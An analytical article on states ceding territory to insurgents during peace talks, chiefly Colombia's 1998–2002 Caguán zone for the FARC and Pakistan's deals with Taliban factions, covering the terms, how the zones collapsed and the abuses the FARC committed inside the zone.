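# Territory ceded to insurgents during peace talks and how it was used

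## What it means to cede territory during peace talks

In some civil wars, a government temporarily cedes territory to insurgents by agreement so that negotiations can begin or a truce can hold. This usually happens when the army is not winning. The insurgents refuse to talk until their leaders have a place to do so without fear of capture or bombing, and they often name the place. If the government accepts, it withdraws its forces or promises not to attack, hoping that talks will achieve what its offensives did not. Colombia did this in 1998 for the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), then the country's largest guerrilla group. Pakistan did it several times after 2004 for factions of the Pakistani Taliban, militants who fight the Pakistani state and are distinct from the Afghan Taliban.

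An enclave is an area where a state withdraws its forces, or promises not to attack, while an armed group keeps its weapons or has yet to surrender them. Ceasefires are common. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) counts 2,202 of them in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020. But a ceasefire may leave forces where they stand, according to the UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs' *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022). A state concedes more when it allows an enclave, because it stops enforcing its will there while its opponent is still armed.

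### Four kinds of grant

The largest concession is full withdrawal, in which state forces leave and the armed group becomes the strongest power in the area. Colombia did this in five southern municipalities (the Caguán zone, about 42,000 km²) for its talks with the FARC. *Zonas desmilitarizadas*, a list of such areas by the Colombian research foundation Fundación Ideas para la Paz, records that the year before, in 1997, the army cleared a single municipality for 32 days so that the FARC would release 70 captured soldiers. No peace talks took place there.

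The Caguán is usually called a "demilitarized zone", which is a little misleading. In the UN guidance, the term means a strip that nobody's troops or equipment may enter, such as the one between the two Koreas. The Colombian foundation uses it more loosely, for an area where the army suspends its operations or presence to make talks possible, or to protect civilians and wounded fighters. Armed guerrillas may stay in such an area.

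A promise not to attack an insurgent group does not change who controls territory. Soldiers may stay in their forts and on the roads, but they do not pursue the group. In February 2005 Pakistan agreed not to target Baitullah Mehsud, a commander in South Waziristan, or his supporters. Mehsud and his supporters were to stop attacking Pakistani targets and deny shelter to foreign militants, but they kept their weapons. Daud Khattak describes these terms in a 2012 review of Pakistan's deals, written for the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. Several other deals of this kind were unwritten, so it is hard for outsiders to tell what each side promised or who broke the deal first.

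In a disarmament camp, by contrast, the fighters gather at an agreed place and the state stays nearby. In 1989 about 900 guerrillas of the M-19, a Colombian movement, assembled at Santo Domingo in the department of Cauca. The government kept its troops in the area but ran no operations, according to Fundación Ideas para la Paz. Assembling like this shows the state how many fighters a group has and where they sleep, the kind of information that parties are generally reluctant to share, according to the UN guidance. Under the Colombian statute quoted in the Government of Colombia's *Decreto 0900 de 2017* (2017), the government and a group's spokesmen may agree to locate the group temporarily in precisely defined zones, where the authorities do not carry out arrest warrants against its members.

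A government can also give in to insurgents' demands about which law applies in an area. In February 2009 the provincial government in north-west Pakistan agreed to apply a regulation based on sharia, Islamic law, in the Swat valley, and the local Taliban leader then declared a ceasefire. Such a concession matters even if no soldiers leave, because it affects civilians who had no part in the fighting and gives the group a victory that it keeps even if the talks fail.

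Actual bargains combine these arrangements. In June 2026 Colombia suspended military operations against the Coordinadora Nacional Ejército Bolivariano (CNEB), a force of FARC dissidents, for six days so that some of its members could travel to a camp in the southern department of Putumayo, as Vanguardia's *¿Por qué el Gobierno frenó las operaciones militares contra disidencia* (2026) reported. The areas also vary widely in size. In 2004 Colombia set aside 368 km² for talks with right-wing paramilitaries, less than a hundredth of the area it had cleared for the FARC. Evidence about one grant may therefore not apply well to another.

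### Two expectations

One argument for ceding territory is that commanders who expect arrest will not come to a meeting, so some safe place is close to a precondition for talks. Ceding territory also gives the government something it can take away. A commander who runs towns, receives diplomats and lives in comfort has more to fear from a new offensive than one hiding in the forest, and he may restrain his men to keep what he has. The government can also learn whether the leaders control their forces. According to the UN guidance, a ceasefire limited to one area can demonstrate this control and help to show whether a wider ceasefire is feasible. If leaders cannot stop their men from fighting in one valley, a national agreement with them is probably not worth much.

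The argument against ceding territory is that the same safety also helps fighters wage war. They no longer have to keep moving, so they can rest, train and recruit, and they can attack targets outside the enclave and return to it. The UN guidance for mediators acknowledges that parties may exploit a preliminary ceasefire to strengthen their positions, and that under a local ceasefire they may redeploy or resupply outside its boundary. It recommends clearly listing prohibited acts and having someone other than the armed group verify whether the group keeps the terms.

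Khattak adds that militants also gained strength through money and prestige. Pakistan paid them compensation for damaged property, and Khattak, who had seen some of the damage, judged that the payments far exceeded it. When Pakistan's military leaders met in 2004 with Nek Muhammad, a little-known militant in his twenties, they raised his standing and lowered that of the tribal elders who had traditionally settled disputes.

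The pessimistic view is based on a commitment problem, in which a group that will be stronger next year cannot credibly promise now that it will not use that strength. But the optimistic and pessimistic expectations are compatible, which makes the cases hard to interpret. A group that is rearming has every reason to avoid fighting while it does so. Both views therefore predict several calm months, so calm alone is not evidence for one over the other.

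### How to judge a case

Restraint is a fall in the group's violence, and it needs to be measured inside the enclave, in the rest of the country and across borders. Calm inside a cleared zone is weak evidence of restraint, since government soldiers have left and the group has none to fight there. A government has least reason to count violence abroad. CNA (2012), a US defence research organisation, found that Pakistan for the most part gave groups that refrained from violence at home free rein to operate in Afghanistan. CRSS's *Deal or no deal?*, from a research centre in Islamabad, describes militants who kept crossing the border during one such agreement, until it was suspended in September 2007. This restraint is selective, because the group keeps peace with the government that made the deal while attacking others, so Pakistan's government could see the deal as a success while Afghanistan's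 saw it as permission for attacks.

In *Does Violence End*, a student research paper at the University of Toronto, Yamada (2026) used the ceasefire dataset and records of individual violent events to compare violence in the twelve months before and after each ceasefire. Battles between states and rebels fell more sharply than other violence, particularly fighting among non-state groups, and the evidence for a general decline was limited. Counting only clashes with the army would therefore tend to overstate how much a truce reduced violence. About three quarters of the agreements in the sample were of the simplest class, which commits the parties to stop fighting but includes no means of checking compliance.

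The choice of dates can make a truce look successful or unsuccessful. To illustrate the data, Yamada gives monthly counts of violent events around a January 2019 ceasefire. There were 113 events in the twelve months before the month of the ceasefire and 187 in the twelve months after it. But March had no events and April had 45, so an observer who reported in March would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who reported in April.

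Rearmament is growth during the truce in fighters, weapons, money, training or territory. Measuring it requires figures from before and after the grant, which are often rough because armed groups do not publish their membership rolls. A larger group is also not always more dangerous. Hanson (2020), in *Good Times and Bad Apples*, studied five rebel movements in north-east India, where the government has tolerated some groups for years under truces. Hanson's team surveyed nearly 400 young men it considered likely recruits, asking them to compare rebel organisations that differed in several features at once. Men from ethnic volunteer organisations were willing to join even in dangerous times, while men the team met in other gathering places would join only when it required few sacrifices.

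A truce changes who joins a rebel group. Hanson told Wesleyan University (2025) that mundane comforts matter to recruits, such as a semi-permanent base, a warm meal, some cigarettes, and a few rupees at the end of the month. Hanson most closely examined the long truce in the Indian state of Nagaland, where the rebels gained recruits and resources but also lost discipline and split into factions. Hanson concludes that toleration weakens rebel groups in the long run.

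That finding is a useful corrective to simple headcounts, though I would not lean on it too heavily elsewhere. 

The Indian truces lasted for years, long enough for discipline to decay, while most of Pakistan's deals broke down within months. Undisciplined recruits also harm the civilians who live near them. Hanson notes that tolerated militias in north-east India tax local people without any formal power to do so.

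The state can also use the time during talks to train soldiers, buy aircraft, find allies or repair its standing with the public, or it can waste it. A group that doubles in size during a truce has still become weaker relative to the army if the army has improved faster, so any assessment of the truce has to cover both sides.

### Why a rise in violence does not settle the matter

The hardest part of judging a grant of territory is estimating what the group would have done without it. Khattak finds that Pakistan signed all the deals he reviewed from a position of weakness, and the first, in April 2004, followed an operation that had failed with heavy casualties. A group that can extract such terms is probably already gaining strength. If its attacks then increase, the enclave may have caused the increase, or the attacks may have increased anyway. The realistic alternative to a grant was also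 seldom the group's defeat, and more often another offensive like the last one.

The same bias can make a grant of territory seem more effective than it was. According to Fundación Ideas para la Paz, the Workers' Revolutionary Party (PRT), a small Colombian group, asked for camps in June 1990 and offered a unilateral ceasefire. It disarmed the following January. The camp may have made disarmament safer and quicker, but it probably did not cause the decision to disarm, which the group had largely made beforehand. Violence is also likely to fall somewhat after an unusually bloody month, whatever the terms of a deal made at that point.

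*Colombia's de la Espriella ends negotiations with armed groups* (Dorado Suaza, 2026) reports that the number of armed actors in Colombia roughly doubled, from 13,000 in 2022 to 27,000 in 2025, during President Gustavo Petro's "Total Peace" policy, which opened talks with many armed groups at once. This growth may well count against the policy as a whole, but the Putumayo camp can't have contributed to it because the camp opened in June 2026.

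No method can show exactly what would have happened without the grant, but some comparisons narrow the possibilities. The enclave explains less of a group's growth if the group was already growing at the same rate before the grant. It explains more if the group's attacks rose mainly in nearby districts, or if captured fighters and hostages turn out to have passed through the enclave. Other armed groups in the same country that received no territory can serve as a rough control if they had similar funding and faced the same army.

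### The cases

The table lists each country's main cases in order. The dates for Colombia up to 2004 follow Fundación Ideas para la Paz, except for the start of the Caguán zone. The foundation counts from 23 October, but the table uses November 1998, when the clearance took effect. For Putumayo, Pulzo's *Integrantes de la CNEB ingresan a Zona de Ubicación Temporal en Putumayo* (2026) reported that 99 CNEB members entered the zone and handed over weapons. *No sabemos para dónde cogieron* (Mejía Serrano, 2026) gave the closing date that the new government ordered, and Pulzo reported in October that the government had extended the deadline for leaving.

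| Place | Group | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Santo Domingo, Cauca, Colombia | M-19 | March 1989 to March 1990 |
| Ovejas, Sucre, Colombia | PRT | August 1990 to January 1991 |
| Camps in five Colombian departments | Popular Liberation Army (EPL) | Nine months from August 1990 |
| Caguán zone, Colombia | FARC | November 1998 to February 2002 |
| Tierralta, Córdoba, Colombia | United Self-Defence Forces of Colombia (AUC), paramilitaries | From May 2004, planned to December 2004 |
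| Disarmament zones across Colombia | FARC | 2017 |
| Valle del Guamuez, Putumayo, Colombia | CNEB members | From June 2026; closure ordered for 30 September 2026, exit deadline later extended |
| Shakai, South Waziristan, Pakistan | Nek Muhammad's faction | April to June 2004 |
| Sararogha, South Waziristan, Pakistan | Baitullah Mehsud's faction | From February 2005 |
| Miranshah, North Waziristan, Pakistan | Local Taliban | 2006 to 2007 |
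| North Waziristan, Pakistan | Hafiz Gul Bahadur's faction | Unwritten; in force in 2012 |
| Swat, Pakistan | Maulana Fazlullah's faction | May to June 2008 |
| Swat, Pakistan | Maulana Fazlullah's faction | February to spring 2009 |
| Pakistan's Afghan border | Tehrik-i-Taliban Pakistan (TTP) | 2021 to 2022 |

The Pakistani dates are less precise than the Colombian ones. For instance, clashes in South Waziristan increased in the months after the Sararogha deal, but the deal has no clear end date. Counts of the deals also vary by source. The Jamestown Foundation's *Pakistan's Peace Talks with Tehreek-e-Taliban Pakistan* lists nine written and unwritten agreements with various jihadist groups between 2004 and 2009, whereas *Negotiating with the Pakistani Taliban and its Implications* (Kalachelvam and Ahmed, 2022) counts three peace deals with the Pakistani Taliban over fifteen years.

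## Colombia's Caguán zone, 1998–2002: its terms and its collapse

The FARC had fought the Colombian state since 1964, and by 1998 it was as strong as it had ever been. Most estimates gave it more than 10,000 fighters, and it funded itself through kidnapping, extortion and taxes on the cocaine trade. It had been overrunning army and police bases since 1996 and held several hundred prisoners. In June 2001 it released 242 soldiers and policemen at a single ceremony. It had captured them about three years earlier at Miraflores, El Billar, Patascoy and four other places, according to *Hechos de Paz XVII*, a documentary history of the talks by the government's peace commissioner (Oficina del Alto Comisionado para la Paz).

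The FARC had already used prisoners to win a smaller troop withdrawal in 1997. In September 1996 it said it was willing to free 70 captured soldiers, but the army resisted leaving any territory, and General Harold Bedoya, one of its most senior officers, said publicly that there would be no clearance for talks. In May 1997 the government gave way, and about 5,000 troops left Cartagena del Chairá, a municipality of 13,161 km² in the southern department of Caquetá. Fundación Ideas para la Paz records that officials met the FARC for five days and that the FARC freed the soldiers about two weeks later. Anyone could check whether this bargain had worked by whether the prisoners came home, but the much larger grant of the following year had no such test.

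### Pastrana's offer

Andrés Pastrana narrowly lost the first round of the 1998 presidential election and made peace the main theme of his campaign for the second, according to *El Caguán*, a short history by the Colombian peace research institute Indepaz. He won, and on 9 July, before taking office, he met the FARC's founder and leader, Manuel Marulanda. The FARC demanded a cleared zone as a precondition for talks, and Pastrana agreed. The talks were to start within his first three months in office, by 7 November.

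In his televised address of 14 October, *Gobierno autoriza despeje en cinco municipios*, Pastrana (1998) ordered the security forces out of five municipalities for 90 days without setting the FARC any conditions. These were San Vicente del Caguán in Caquetá, and Uribe, Mesetas, La Macarena and Vista Hermosa in Meta. He said the main purpose was to create a climate of trust. He told residents that the zone would bind them more closely to the rest of the country, and that other Colombians had much to learn there about ecology.

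The legal basis was Law 418 of December 1997, which Oficina del Alto Comisionado para la Paz's *Hechos de Paz XIX* reprints with the other legal texts of the process. Once the government had recognised an armed group's political character, Article 8 let it negotiate with the group and agree on temporary zones free of arrests. Arrest warrants stayed suspended until the government decided otherwise or declared the process over. The president could decide where to station the security forces, provided that he did not infringe the local community's rights. The same article made the security forces responsible for protecting the guerrillas inside the zone, although there were none in the Caguán. Because of this provision, Congress seems to have had in mind something like the earlier disarmament camps.

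Resolution 85, which Pastrana's government issued on the day of his address, put the law into effect. It opened the talks, recognised the FARC as a political organisation, and established the zone from 7 November 1998 to 7 February 1999 "for the exclusive purpose" of holding the talks. The suspension of arrest warrants covered only people legally taking part in the talks, though the law allowed a broader suspension. This limit had little effect in practice because nobody was left in the zone to arrest the other guerrillas.

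The resolution named the zone's municipalities without giving its area or population, and sources disagree about the area. The peace commissioner's figure of 42,139 km² is the best available, and Fundación Ideas para la Paz uses it too. Indepaz gives 47,000 km² without explaining the difference. Amnesty International's *San Vicente del Caguán tras la ruptura de las conversaciones de paz* (2002), based partly on a visit that May, puts the population at about 100,000, nearly half of them in San Vicente. The zone included many of the FARC's traditional strongholds, so the government already had little control over much of the countryside it ceded.

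### What the grant left out

The most important omission from the zone's terms was a ceasefire. In Resolution 85, the government credited the FARC with an expressed will for peace and asked nothing else of it. The two sides kept fighting elsewhere in the country while their delegates talked in San Vicente. Guerrilla attacks outside the zone therefore did not violate its terms, but they gave Colombians a reason to want it closed.

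The government set no rules for how the FARC should behave inside the zone, such as whether it could tax residents, try them or hold captives. Amnesty International reports that the FARC forced prosecutors and judges to leave. The state opened ombudsman's offices where residents could at least file complaints, and in 1999 it created a civic police force of 60 officially unarmed members. The mayors chose half and the FARC chose the rest.

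The FARC blocked international inspection of the zone, an area slightly larger than Switzerland. Resolution 39 of June 1999 provided for an international commission that would meet at least every three months and report on how the zone was working, so that the government could make sure nobody used it for other purposes. In July the FARC froze the talks over the plan, and the government withdrew it. A year later the FARC refused again, saying it would accept a commission to verify agreements reached under the negotiating agenda, but not one to verify its own conduct. This position had some logic, since the government had never written down what conduct it expected. But the refusal meant that no independent observer could say what was happening in the zone.

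Pastrana said in his address that his peace commissioner had held difficult consultations before the clearance. Respected community members in San Vicente told Amnesty International that nobody had ever consulted them. Espinosa and Ruiz, who had both taught in rural schools in La Macarena, wrote in *Caminando el despeje* that "uncertainty" and "anxiety" best described the mood in the region as the clearance approached.

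The courts did not make up for these gaps. Bedoya, by then retired, and another citizen, Jaime Alberto Duque, asked the Consejo de Estado, Colombia's highest administrative court, to annul the resolutions. They argued that the government had given a piece of national territory, which the state could not control, as a reward to a group that kidnapped, murdered and recruited children. The court rejected the case in September 2001, holding that Law 418 allowed such zones and that later crimes in the zone could not make its creation unlawful. Only the president, who had staked the most on the talks, could suspend them or close the zone.

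### Freezes and extensions

The first dispute was about the withdrawal. The government wanted to leave a small unarmed contingent at the base of the Cazadores Battalion in San Vicente, and the FARC would not start talks until it left. The last soldiers left on 15 December 1998, 38 days into the zone's planned 90. On 7 January 1999 Pastrana came to San Vicente to open the talks and sat beside an empty chair because Marulanda had stayed away. The FARC said there was a plot to kill Marulanda.

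Twelve days later the FARC froze the talks and demanded that the government act against the paramilitaries, who had just killed scores of civilians. The government extended the zone anyway. Talks resumed in April, and in May the two sides agreed on an agenda of twelve topics, ranging from employment and land to the justice system and foreign relations. Two years later the negotiators were still hearing from employers and trade unions on the first topic, economic growth and jobs.

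The zone also divided the government. Defence minister Rodrigo Lloreda resigned in May 1999 over Pastrana's handling of it, and according to Indepaz, 14 discontented officers also resigned. Talks froze in July over inspection, and formal negotiations did not open until 24 October.

That December the FARC announced that it would stop offensive operations against the security forces nationwide from the 20th until 10 January. The Oficina del Alto Comisionado para la Paz lists no other nationwide pause in its chronology, which runs to October 2001.

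The government also interrupted the process. In May 2000 a bomb fastened around the neck of Elvia Cortés killed her, and Pastrana suspended an international hearing on drug crops due to take place in the zone. Within days his peace commissioner, Camilo Gómez, said that the FARC increasingly appeared not to have done it. The hearing went ahead in June with delegates from 21 countries. In September a captured guerrilla, Arnubio Ramos, hijacked the airliner taking him to a court hearing and diverted it to San Vicente. The FARC returned the plane but refused to hand him over. In November it again froze the talks over the paramilitaries, and they did not resume until February 2001. The FARC's three freezes lasted about nine months in total.

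The government extended the zone ten times up to October 2001, according to the resolutions, and an eleventh time in January 2002. Fundación Ideas para la Paz lists only three extensions.

| Date of decision | Length | State of the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 1998 | 7 November to 7 February | Not yet begun |
| 5 February 1999 | 90 days | Frozen by the FARC |
| 7 May 1999 | 30 days | Agenda agreed the day before |
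| 4 June 1999 | Six months | Preparing for negotiations |
| 1 December 1999 | Six months | Under way |
| 6 June 2000 | Six months | Under way |
| 6 December 2000 | Officially 45 days, but next renewed on 31 January | Frozen by the FARC |
| 31 January 2001 | Four days | Frozen by the FARC |
| 4 February 2001 | Five days | Frozen, with a leaders' meeting arranged |
| 9 February 2001 | Officially nine months, but next renewed after eight | Resumed that day |
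| 7 October 2001 | To 20 January 2002 | Under way |
| 20 January 2002 | To 10 April 2002 | Ceasefire timetable agreed |

Four of the eleven renewals came while the FARC was refusing to negotiate. For two years Pastrana made little use of his power to take the zone away, although the FARC clearly wanted to keep it. In a January 2001 letter, the FARC told him that the talks would stay frozen and asked him to extend the zone until the end of his term.

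Pastrana then extended the zone by only four days and proposed a meeting with Marulanda. Marulanda agreed, Pastrana added five more days, and on 9 February the FARC ended its freeze on the talks. The short deadline probably helped, but Marulanda had asked for a meeting two weeks before Pastrana set the deadline, so it may have affected only when they met.

### The agreements of 2001

In February 2001, Pastrana and Marulanda signed an agreement at Los Pozos, the village that hosted the talks, which began to add terms that the original grant had omitted. Both sides affirmed that the zone existed only for the peace process. They promised to set up a body by 15 February to evaluate whether the zone was serving that purpose, but they did not create it until 11 May. It had one member from the government and one from the FARC, so its inspections were hardly independent.

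In March 2001, 28 months after the zone began, the negotiators gave foreign governments a formal role by setting up a commission of ten facilitating countries: Canada, Cuba, France, Italy, Mexico, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Venezuela. The commission was meant to help the talks along, not to police the zone.

The most tangible result came in June, when the FARC released more than 300 soldiers and policemen, most of them unilaterally, and the government moved 14 sick guerrillas out of prison. The 1997 clearance had also produced results that both sides could count.

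The ceasefire talks produced no ceasefire. The negotiators first raised the subject in April 2000 and exchanged secret proposals that July. A year later the FARC published its proposal, and the government published its own the next day. In July 2001 the FARC also kidnapped Alan Jara, a former governor of Meta, and three German aid workers within a few days of each other. In September it kidnapped and killed Consuelo Araújo Noguera, a former culture minister.

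Under this pressure the two sides signed another agreement on 5 October, at San Francisco de la Sombra, with the clearest rules the zone ever had. Elected mayors and municipal officials were to be the only local authority, the civic police were to keep order, and election candidates could campaign freely. The FARC also promised to order its members to stop *pescas milagrosas* ("miraculous catches"), in which guerrillas blocked a road and kidnapped travellers who looked worth a ransom. According to the peace commissioner, the FARC broke the agreement three days later by seizing two policemen and four civilians on a road. It soon confirmed that the policemen were dead.

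Pastrana had extended the zone but tightened control of its edges. He ordered more checkpoints on the roads and rivers into and out of it, increased surveillance of the airspace, and required foreign visitors to get permits. These measures addressed a real weakness, since the army could search traffic around the zone without the FARC's consent. But they came almost three years after the zone opened, and the FARC treated them as a change in the terms. It made lifting them its main demand, and the talks stalled for the rest of the year.

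### The end of the zone

On 9 January 2002 Pastrana announced that the FARC had abandoned the talks and gave it 48 hours to leave the zone. James LeMoyne, a United Nations envoy, and the ambassadors of the facilitating countries spent the next few days trying to prevent a war over the territory. On 14 January, hours before the army was due to move in, the FARC dropped its objection to the controls. On 20 January the two sides agreed on a timetable for a ceasefire by 7 April, and Pastrana extended the zone to 10 April. He got more from the FARC in eleven days of threatening to close the zone than in the previous three months of talks, although foreign mediation may have mattered as much as the threat.

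The timetable did not require the FARC to stop fighting during the negotiations, and the group stepped up its attacks. On 20 February members of its Teófilo Forero column hijacked an airliner, forced it to land on a highway and kidnapped a passenger, Senator Jorge Eduardo Gechem Turbay, who chaired the Senate's peace commission. That evening Pastrana ended the talks and closed the zone from midnight, which is why some sources date its end to 21 February. Air raids began at once.

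The hijacking triggered the collapse but was not its only cause. By then Pastrana had six months left in office, and he had already defended the zone after several kidnappings and killings. The FARC may have expected him to do so again, but it had also prepared for him to end the zone, and its fighters had left the five towns before the army's offensive began.

### After the army returned

The security forces retook the towns in an operation that killed or injured several civilians, Amnesty International reports, but the FARC kept control of much of its old rural territory. The Cazadores Battalion, whose soldiers had been the last to leave in 1998, returned to San Vicente. Its jurisdiction covered only the urban area, and its men rarely left their base. Specialised mobile brigades did the limited fighting in rural areas.

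On 23 February 2002 the FARC kidnapped Ingrid Betancourt, a presidential candidate, as she travelled by road to San Vicente to call for respect for the residents' rights. Very few political killings had been reported in San Vicente in the zone's last months, but between 20 February and the end of September the ombudsman's office recorded 17 such killings of civilians there and 78 in the other four municipalities. Unofficial counts were considerably higher, and outsiders could hardly reach the rural areas to check.

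Soldiers, paramilitaries and guerrillas all attacked or threatened civilians. The army suspected residents of supporting the FARC because they had lived alongside it for three years, while the guerrillas wanted to stop them from helping the army. Soldiers detained people without warrants and at one point were reportedly holding about 70 suspects at the Cazadores base. When Amnesty International asked the battalion's commander about five people detained on 30 April, he said his men had caught them committing a crime. The local ombudsman denied this, and one of the five had been at work in a shop.

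Some residents remembered the zone as three years of relative calm and prosperity despite the FARC's abuses. That calm is weak evidence that the FARC showed restraint. Visitors to the talks had brought money into San Vicente, and in February 2001 the government had made the five municipalities a priority for social investment, with extra funds for as long as the zone lasted. After closing the zone, the government promised more help, but by October 2002 San Vicente had received neither the economic support nor the protection promised.

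## What the FARC did inside the Caguán zone

The FARC was already powerful in the five municipalities before the army left. In the early 1990s it chose the lower Caguán, downriver from San Vicente, as a rear area, according to *Control armado y comportamiento electoral* (Higuera-Mendieta, 2017), a working paper for Colombia's central bank. The group had an officers' school on the Yarí plains and taxed the region's coca and cattle. Some of what outsiders saw in the zone after 1998 would therefore probably have happened anyway. The clearance let the FARC do these things openly and in the towns as well as the countryside.

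Human Rights Watch (2001) had unusually good access. Its staff visited in May and June 2000, interviewed FARC commanders, witnesses and victims' relatives, and reported their findings a year later in a letter to Marulanda. Espinosa and Ruiz, the former rural teachers, returned to a river settlement in La Macarena in January 2001 and kept a diary. *Fuerzas Militares de Colombia Ejército Nacional VI División* (Ceballos Bedoya, Murillo and colleagues, 2017) gives the army's version, based on military archives and interviews with soldiers, officials and residents. Its working hypothesis was that the army had kept to its constitutional duties, and the army had no troops in the zone while it lasted, so its claims about events there need support from other sources.

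### Local rule and justice

At La Macarena's airstrip, a banner advertised the FARC's "National Complaints and Claims Office", open from nine to one and from two to five. Espinosa and Ruiz followed one dispute that ended up there. A farmer had closed a path across his land that his neighbour needed in the rainy season. A FARC commander told the neighbour to find another route and tear down a bridge he had built. The commander's superior reversed the order, but a third commander reinstated it. Then two of the farmer's nephews, who were guerrillas, arrived armed and made the neighbour destroy the bridge a second time.

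A more senior commander at the complaints office advised the neighbour to close a path on his own land in return. The closure cut off two families who had nothing to do with the quarrel. The neighbour could not get through until months later, when the commander of the whole front sent a commission that let him pass.

The residents could at least appeal, and the FARC disarmed the two nephews and reportedly made them dig trenches. But nobody at the first meeting had dared to contradict the commander, although most of the elected community council thought his order was stupid. The council had settled an earlier quarrel between the same two men, over cows that ate a patch of coca. This time its president said he could do nothing because the neighbour had gone to the FARC first. The guerrillas' courts thus weakened a council that had been working reasonably well.

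In town, the FARC made drunks and brawlers clean pavements and gardens. It banned river traffic from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., both for its own security and to prevent night-time accidents, which had been frequent. The unarmed civic police broke up fights and directed traffic, but Espinosa and Ruiz had no doubt that the guerrillas' authority counted for more.

Many residents valued the order the FARC imposed. Ceballos Bedoya and colleagues acknowledge that people in San Vicente at first felt a certain security because the FARC put an end to robberies, killings and street fights. Their acknowledgment is more believable because they had little reason to credit the FARC with anything. They add that the FARC soon abused its position with searches, house raids and unlawful detentions, which residents reported to the ombudsman's office.

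The FARC expelled prosecutors from the zone. Raúl Reyes, a member of the group's ruling secretariat, told Human Rights Watch that the FARC could not accept judges or prosecutors there because they were "repressive", and the Attorney General's office confirmed that the FARC had let none in. The FARC held its own trials instead. Human Rights Watch found that the accused rarely learned the charges, were sometimes absent from their own trials, and could not appeal even a death sentence.

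The FARC was much more lenient with its own men. Two of its fighters murdered three American civilians in March 1999. Commanders told Human Rights Watch that the FARC had found the two men guilty and sentenced them to dig 55 yards of trench and clear some land.

### Abductions and killings

Human Rights Watch directly investigated three abductions in San Vicente. In one, three men with pistols seized Juan de Jesús Ossa, a young man who worked in a bistro on the main square, and drove him away in a taxi with covered number plates. Witnesses said the abduction happened on 3 November 1998, four days before the zone formally began. Ossa had apparently boasted while drunk that he worked for the government.

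In April 1999 uniformed guerrillas took sixteen-year-old Guillermo Lombana from outside his home. A few days later he appeared on national television, looking frightened, and confessed to working for the paramilitaries. His father went from commander to commander and learned nothing. Guerrillas reportedly seized William Vargas, a 27-year-old metalworker, the day after they took Lombana.

The investigators spoke to eyewitnesses and relatives, but the strongest evidence came from the FARC itself. On 28 May 1999 a commander called Joaquín met officials from the ombudsman's office. He apparently confirmed that the FARC had executed Ossa as a military spy, though he offered no proof. The officials also heard that the FARC was holding and prosecuting Lombana and Vargas.

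At the same meeting Joaquín acknowledged ten more killings. Three of the victims belonged to a Gnostic Christian group that wanted to buy land near Puerto Rico, just outside the zone. Prosecutors later concluded that the FARC had killed ten other members of the group. A second commander told the press that he had ordered the killings to keep paramilitaries out of the zone.

Human Rights Watch received reports of more than twenty other suspected executions, which it did not investigate in the same way. In August 2000 the ombudsman's office said it had confirmed 22 abductions and 23 killings since the zone began, though not all were clearly the work of the FARC. These figures are best read as a minimum, because the FARC often hid such abductions. The ombudsman's staff could take complaints but had no power to stop the abuses.

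Even so, the same office counted about four times as many political killings in the months after the zone closed, although it may have used a different definition. This helps explain why people who feared the FARC also feared its departure.

CODHES, a Colombian group that monitors displacement, estimated that at least 3,700 people left the zone in 1999. Some had received threats, and others feared that the FARC would recruit their children or accuse them of paramilitary links. According to Ceballos Bedoya and colleagues, the Consejo de Estado, which had upheld the zone's legality in 2001, later ordered the state to compensate the family of a taxi driver murdered there. The state therefore remained responsible for at least some of what happened in the zone, even though it had withdrawn its forces lawfully.

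### Child recruits

The ombudsman's office had a list of fourteen children whose families said the FARC had recruited them in the zone in 1999, including an eleven-year-old girl. Human Rights Watch visited several of the families and confirmed that five of the children had joined, though one had since left. The family of a sixth said the child had never joined. The list was probably far from complete. A woman in San Vicente who campaigned for the return of child recruits said she knew the names of more than a hundred from that municipality alone.

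None of the families who spoke to Human Rights Watch said that the FARC had taken their children by force. Recruiters promised a better life to children who were poor or unhappy at home. Ceballos Bedoya and colleagues, however, write that the FARC demanded children from families as a test of loyalty. Both accounts may be true of different places or years, but Human Rights Watch interviewed the families at the time.

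Leaving was much harder than joining. Children needed a commander's permission, and the UN human rights office reported that the FARC shot deserters regardless of age. One girl of thirteen got out in May 2000, when her mother came to the camp to ask for her. She described sexual abuse by a thirty-year-old commander, and said that about fourteen of the 130 or so fighters in her unit were under fifteen and at least half were under eighteen. The ombudsman's office estimated that 60 per cent of all FARC fighters were under fifteen. That figure looks far too high, although one unit can't disprove it.

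The FARC had supposedly set a minimum age of fifteen for recruits in 1996, but one of its commanders admitted to Human Rights Watch that it had not enforced the rule until recently. In April 2000 Jorge Briceño, the military leader known as Mono Jojoy, admitted in a speech in San Vicente that recruiting younger children had been a mistake. Residents said some children then came home. In February 2001 the FARC handed 62 more to Unicef, the UN children's agency.

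The FARC also recruited children outside the zone, but inside it recruiters had free access to the towns. Parents could find the camps and commanders more easily there, but they had to beg for their children's release because the zone had no prosecutor or judge to order it.

### Hostages

Human Rights Watch could not investigate reports that the FARC held kidnap victims in the zone, but it considered the reports credible. Its main source was the UN human rights office, which named two children, Andrés Felipe Navas, aged three, and Clara Olivia Pantoja, aged five. Kidnappers had seized both in Bogotá and held them in the zone until their families paid.

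A retired army colonel, Germán Pataquiva, went further, telling Ceballos Bedoya and colleagues that the FARC forced farmers to build *palomeras*, tiny one-room huts with a hole in the floor, so that it could move captives from house to house unseen. His account is specific enough to be plausible, but the army had left the area he was describing.

The FARC also released captured soldiers in the zone. In mid-2001 Espinosa and Ruiz watched it hand a group of them to the Red Cross at the complaints office in La Macarena, in front of most of the local farmers. The handover shows that the FARC could bring prisoners into the zone and gather them there, but it does not show where they were held before.

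The FARC probably used the zone to hold some hostages. The army history reports that kidnappings in the department of Caquetá rose from 35 in 1997 to 130 in 1998, and it attributes the jump to the ease of holding captives in the zone. The figures don't support that explanation, because the zone existed for only the last eight weeks of 1998 and the count then fell every year, to 80 in 1999, 59 in 2000 and 27 in 2001. They aren't good evidence that the FARC held no hostages there either, because they would probably miss anyone kidnapped in another department and brought in.

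### Coca, taxes and land

Before the clearance, farmers in La Macarena needed a permit to carry petrol, which they used to turn coca leaf into paste. They planted coca away from their houses, and one woman told Espinosa and Ruiz that she used to smuggle paste to the city of Villavicencio inside bunches of plantains or tied around her waist. By 2001 people were buying processing chemicals freely, planting close to home and selling paste openly in town, though only to the one buyer the FARC had authorised.

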